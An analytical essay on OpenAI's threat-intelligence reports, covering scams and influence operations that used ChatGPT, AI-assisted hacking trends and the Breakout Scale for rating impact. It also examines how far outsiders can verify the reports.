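The team came into regular contact with Meta through its work on scams. In the first scam case that OpenAI published, people used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for a romance scam. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared its findings, and Meta then traced the activity to what seemed to be a new scam compound in Cambodia. A tip from Meta later led OpenAI to another group of accounts, which may also have been part of a Cambodian scam.

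By June 2025 the team had seen enough scams to describe a common pattern. A scammer contacts a stranger, stirs up a strong emotion such as attraction or fear, and then asks for money. OpenAI calls these stages the ping, the zing and the sting.

"Date Bait", a case from February 2026, had all three. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted them, then human staff using ChatGPT took over and pressed them for larger and larger payments. A few of the scammers were open with ChatGPT about their work, and at least one gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking it for tax advice.

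Influence operations make up about half of the cases that OpenAI has listed individually, including all five of those listed since June 2026. None of the reports has a case study on child exploitation or violent threats, although OpenAI has been recruiting investigators for both. It may have good reasons to keep such cases private, since publishing them could expose victims or people who turn out to be harmless. But their absence means the reports overstate how much of the team's work concerns influence operations, the speciality of its best-known member.

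### Shorter reports without named authors

Most case studies in the 2025 reports covered the actor, the behaviour, the "completions" (the text or code that the model had produced) and the impact, in that order. This made cases easy to compare, but it worked less well when most of an operation took place outside ChatGPT.

The later reports follow the operation more closely. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered a single theme, and one of its two cases concerned comments about data centres and electricity prices. For the Burke Institute case in August, OpenAI replaced the earlier sections on behaviour and completions with sections called "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity".

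OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations. "Dark Clark" was a Russian campaign in Latin America that used a fake research centre. In "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write to editors and draft internal reports. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles across about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

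OpenAI has also reissued older case studies as separate web pages, but the dates on these pages are unreliable for putting the cases in order. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) is dated 1 October 2025, although the report it comes from appeared on 7 October. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) is dated 1 June, nine days before the original. OpenAI seems to have used the first day of the month.

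The OpenAI report of February 2025 names Nimmo, Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley as its authors, but those of June and August 2026 name only "OpenAI", which makes it harder to be sure which team wrote them. There is other evidence that the Intelligence and Investigations team wrote the June report, because OpenAI invited the public to an event at which members of the team would discuss "their latest report".

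The website heading on a report probably reflects the audience OpenAI had in mind, and does not prove whom the team reports to. OpenAI put the first two reports under Security and most of the later ones under Global Affairs, the name of the department that plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits accuse of overruling the investigators. The October 2025 report had "global-affairs" in its web address, but when OpenAI reissued the Stop News case from that report, it put the page under Safety.

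### What AI gives hackers

In the February 2024 disclosure, OpenAI said its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. It based this on earlier tests by outside security experts, who had compared GPT-4 with publicly available non-AI tools. The five hacking groups' requests were consistent with those tests. The finding was reasonable at the time, but it applied to GPT-4, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.

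OpenAI still held a similar view in October 2025. The team had found hackers using ChatGPT to improve their phishing messages and debug their code, often through requests that looked innocent on their own. It found no evidence that the models had given the hackers new offensive capabilities, and said the models had consistently refused openly malicious requests.

By August 2026 the company's tone was very different. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post from 7 August titled "Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities" and one from 10 August about a closing "Cyber Defense Window". OpenAI would be unlikely to choose such titles for models that offered hackers only incremental help.

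The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, has also become more worried. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, it judged that AI was unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. At the review's launch on 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that Britain might face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne was worried because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale, though he did not think AI had created new ways to attack. Software companies were already fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such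 flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed much of the rise to widely available hacking software, some of it designed for security testing, which attackers were combining with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

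OpenAI had reported a similar finding in 2025, but it offered the absence of new capabilities as good news. The NCSC's account is much less reassuring because it suggests that attacks can increase sharply without new capabilities, as AI makes the old methods faster and cheaper. In December 2026 the agency went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risks for every organisation.

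The team's main reports add little information about this, because their last case study on hacking appeared in October 2025, before the rise that the NCSC describes. Even if the team publishes more of them, it will see only part of the problem, because OpenAI has no record of what attackers do with open models on their own computers.

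## How impact is measured and how far the reports can be checked

OpenAI usually ends a case study on an influence operation by rating the operation on Nimmo's Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Few of its ratings were above Category Two before October 2026, when it reported its first Category Five.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the scale in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, to help researchers who have just found an operation judge how serious it is. These researchers seldom know what the operators wanted to achieve, let alone whether they achieved it. The scale therefore relies on where a post appears, which communities share it and who repeats it, all of which anyone can observe.

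| Category | How far the operation spreads |
| --- | --- |
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several platforms but only one community, or several communities on only one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it |
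| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The categories rank operations by where their material spread, not by how many people saw it or what they did afterwards. A rumour that convinces ten thousand members of a single Facebook group is still Category One, while a false story printed in a national newspaper is Category Four even if hardly anyone reads it. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents this as an advantage, because analysts can rate an operation without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour, which are very hard to measure. According to *On Disinformation* (Wanless, 2020), what researchers know about the impact of influence operations comes largely from social media companies' data. A rating is therefore a quick estimate of how far an operation's material spread, not evidence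 that it changed anyone's beliefs or vote.

For operations at the bottom of the scale, OpenAI also looks at whether real people responded. "High Five", an operation in the June 2025 report, posted large numbers of comments on Facebook and TikTok. OpenAI found that most had no replies, likes or shares, and the rest had only single-digit numbers. It rated the operation Category Two because it was active on several platforms but few real people seemed to have shared its content.

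Even simple engagement figures need interpretation. Another operation from the same report, "VAGue Focus", had an X account with 17,000 followers. Someone had created the account in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days and then left it silent until mid-2024. OpenAI thought this was typical of a hijacked account and discounted the followers. It put the public part of the operation at the low end of Category Two and said it had too little evidence to judge the rest, which included social engineering (tricking chosen people into helping).

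More evidence might not have solved that problem, because an operation can have an effect without spreading anything, for example by persuading one official to hand over a document. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) similarly argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need a large audience. The paper draws on a case Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a commercial service used Claude to run fake personas for its clients. Anthropic called for new ways to evaluate operations that build relationships and join communities. If AI makes it easy to befriend fifty useful people over several months, an operation could succeed that way and still get the lowest rating.

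### How Dark Clark reached Category Five

The two operations in the October 2026 report depended much more on spreading stories, so the scale fits them better. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark used a fake persona, Mia Clark, to run the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research.

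The operators' false stories contributed more to the rating. In Peru, they posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. Matching stories then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two more cases. In Bolivia, a fake recording about water cuts in La Paz led the government to issue a denial. In Ecuador, fact-checkers at Lupa Media debunked a video claiming that the government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

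Johnson treats the fact-checks and denials as signs of a high-impact campaign. They suggest that the stories had spread widely enough to worry people, but an official who denies a rumour is hardly amplifying it in the ordinary sense. The Peruvian case fits the 2020 definitions better. Press coverage is enough to put it in Category Four, and a single remark by the politician plausibly raises it to Five.

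Category Five seems right for what OpenAI could confirm. Category Six could be argued because, according to the operators' internal reports, some schools held the events and sent back photographs, which sounds like "concrete action". But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value.

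OpenAI gave the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, two ratings. It put the operation's articles in Category Four because almost 100 of them had appeared in real publications under the names of seven invented journalists, the latest in October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, although Antoniuk reports that one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The articles drew few comments or shares. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted very little attention, and OpenAI rated these Category Two.

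### What AI added

OpenAI's conclusion that AI only made parts of these operations easier is mostly convincing for Dark Clark. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. People hired the researchers and persuaded a newspaper to run a story. But the operators also used ChatGPT to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. If the Bolivian recording came from one of those scripts, AI contributed to one of the operation's most successful fakes.

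AI probably mattered more to Bogus Bylines. Its operators worked mostly in Persian and had to persuade editors to accept long English articles from people who did not exist. They could have paid a good translator, but ChatGPT was presumably cheaper and available at any hour. No one can tell how many of the articles editors would have accepted without that help. By comparison, the comments the same people produced with ChatGPT drew little attention without an editor to give them an audience.

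The Breakout Scale does not measure how much AI contributed, since an operation can fail despite a lot of help from AI or succeed with almost none. In its first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI said there had been "no significant audience increase due to our services". Testing that claim would require comparing the audience an operation reached with the audience it would have reached without AI, and a rating covers only the audience it reached.

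OpenAI also said in October 2026 that, across the 30 influence operations it had exposed, those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This finding is plausible, but it is partly true by definition if OpenAI measured reach with the Breakout Scale, on which any operation that mainstream media amplify is at least a Category Four.

### Linvill's objection and Nimmo's reply

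Darren Linvill, a Clemson University professor who studies disinformation, doubted that Nimmo was well placed to judge impact. In the October 2024 profile of Nimmo, also carried by the Sun Journal, Linvill said that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and has "certain incentives to downplay the impact". OpenAI had a lot at stake before that year's presidential election, and Nimmo was reporting that none of the posts he had found had gone viral.

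Nimmo replied that he measures impact with a scale he developed at Graphika before the 2020 election. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he makes up the ratings to suit his employer. He published the definitions more than three years before he joined OpenAI, and anyone can apply them to the evidence in a report and object if the rating looks too low. OpenAI has also now published a Category Five rating, though this was less awkward for the company than it might have been because the same report played down AI's role.

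The reply does not address the evidence behind a rating. OpenAI's investigators decide which posts belong to an operation, partly from account data that nobody else can see. If they miss the one post that a celebrity shared, the rating will be too low. Missing evidence can only lower a rating, so an honest oversight has the same effect as the incentive Linvill described, and it makes sense to read each rating as a minimum.

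OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. A long run of low ratings might mean that propaganda made with AI rarely works, or that the team mostly catches careless operators. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan hinted at the second explanation in the same profile, arguing that the company had to practise on people who make "dumb mistakes" before it could catch sophisticated ones. Even so, other researchers quoted in the profile called the reports essential, particularly as X and other companies were doing less to counter disinformation.

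### The data centre report

In June 2026 OpenAI published a report on a subject in which it had a financial interest. The company has been raising money to build data centres in the United States, where many people do not want them nearby, and the report described Chinese accounts that had joined the argument against them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI "is not a neutral party" on the subject.

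The evidence of deception is fairly strong. In the campaign OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories. The operators also had ChatGPT edit work reports about making their accounts look credible and avoiding detection. OpenAI judged that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents.

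OpenAI found no sign that the data centre campaign had spread beyond the accounts running it. Its report gives only one rating, a Category One under the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs". CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2, while SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* applied the Category One to the data centre campaign. Category Two would fit that campaign better because its material appeared on several platforms. Nimmo wanted other researchers to be able to replicate ratings on his scale, which would be easier if OpenAI published a rating for each campaign.

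The second campaign involved a more direct conflict of interest, because OpenAI linked it to a group of X accounts that claimed ChatGPT user data had been compromised. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on their public behaviour to make the link. Some had reposted or otherwise promoted posts from the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts. On one occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Most or all of the accounts quoting it were new, with few or no followers, and X seems to have suspended them independently.

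This makes coordination likely, and other researchers could check much of it if they had the account names. It does not show whether any data leaked. OpenAI called the claims "entirely false", and Nimmo said the breach "never happened", but outsiders cannot verify these denials.

OpenAI also argued that two failed campaigns mattered. It described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership, and compared the attack on its reputation with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare earth companies, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant had documented. The comparison is reasonable, but it gives a lot of weight to posts that almost nobody read.

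The headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) added that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". SlashGear's headline wrongly suggested that OpenAI was blaming fake accounts for Americans' dislike of data centres. SlashGear's article cited a Gallup poll in which more Americans said they would oppose a data centre near them than a nuclear power plant. The headline shows how easily a report on foreign interference can make domestic opponents look like dupes, even when its writers try to avoid this.

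Nimmo told CyberScoop that the debate had existed before the operation, that many people on both sides held their views sincerely, and that he had seen no sign that the operation had succeeded. At the OpenAI event in June, he and Zhang stressed that the team investigates deception and hidden coordination and does not try to suppress legitimate debate. These statements and the low rating are good evidence that OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign's reach. Its decision to give a whole report to two unsuccessful campaigns against its own industry is harder to defend, because its previous report had covered seven cases on a range of subjects.

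OpenAI has connected the team's findings with its policy agenda. In the February 2025 report, it tied the work to its aim of building "democratic AI" and to its Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals published the month before. The October 2025 report linked to OpenAI's submission to the US government on the planned AI Action Plan. In 2026, OpenAI used the phrase "democratic AI" at the start of the June report, the one closest to its commercial interests, but not in the opening paragraphs of the February and August reports.

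### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check most of what an operation did in public. For example, Brandt found in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* that the International Burke Institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and that none of them had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the website that it had published nothing before October 2025, although it had existed since February. In the Dark Clark case, Lupa Media's fact-check and the Bolivian government's denial both came out months before OpenAI's report, so OpenAI cannot have influenced them.

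The Bogus Bylines case is harder to check because OpenAI did not name the publications. It may have wanted to spare editors who had been fooled, but without a list, outsiders cannot easily confirm the number of articles or judge how mainstream the outlets were.

Findings from other companies, such as Microsoft's on the five hacking groups and Meta's on the romance scam, can be stronger evidence because those companies have their own private data. But companies that exchange leads are not fully independent, and one company's mistake could end up in another's report.

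Journalists and researchers have also found evidence about who was behind Dark Clark. OpenAI saw possible links to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. According to Lautman, the research group INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner found invoices in July 2026 showing that Politology had paid for access to ChatGPT and Claude. The group did not establish that those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. OpenAI's own evidence includes the operators' claims of credit for stunts already linked to Politology, but these carry little weight because the operators exaggerated so much. OpenAI was right not to attribute Dark Clark to Politology.

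Outsiders usually cannot check the connection between the public material and the people behind it. Anyone who finds the Social Research Center's articles can read them, but OpenAI based its conclusion that Russians controlled the centre largely on the operators' use of ChatGPT for reports that discussed staff pay, hiring and firing. Only OpenAI has those conversations, and it chooses which extracts, if any, to publish.

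The team's error rate is also unknown, because OpenAI does not appear to have published how many accounts the team has banned in total or how many of those bans were mistaken. Mistakes are possible because honest users can resemble operators. For example, somebody in China who used a VPN and asked in Chinese for a few English comments on electricity prices would have several things in common with the people behind "Data Center Bandwagon". To tell them apart, investigators would need to find coordinated posting or documents like the work reports.

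No one can count the operations that the team never detected. Some of the most capable operators may avoid ChatGPT. OpenAI says that China's "cyber special operations" favour locally run Chinese models.

Independent research on AI companies' threat reports still seems limited. *Towards A New Toolkit* uses case studies to test the Breakout Scale but does not check the companies' evidence. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to include an outside review of the underlying accounts. To estimate how often the team is wrong, a reviewer would need a random sample of its closed cases, including ones OpenAI never published.
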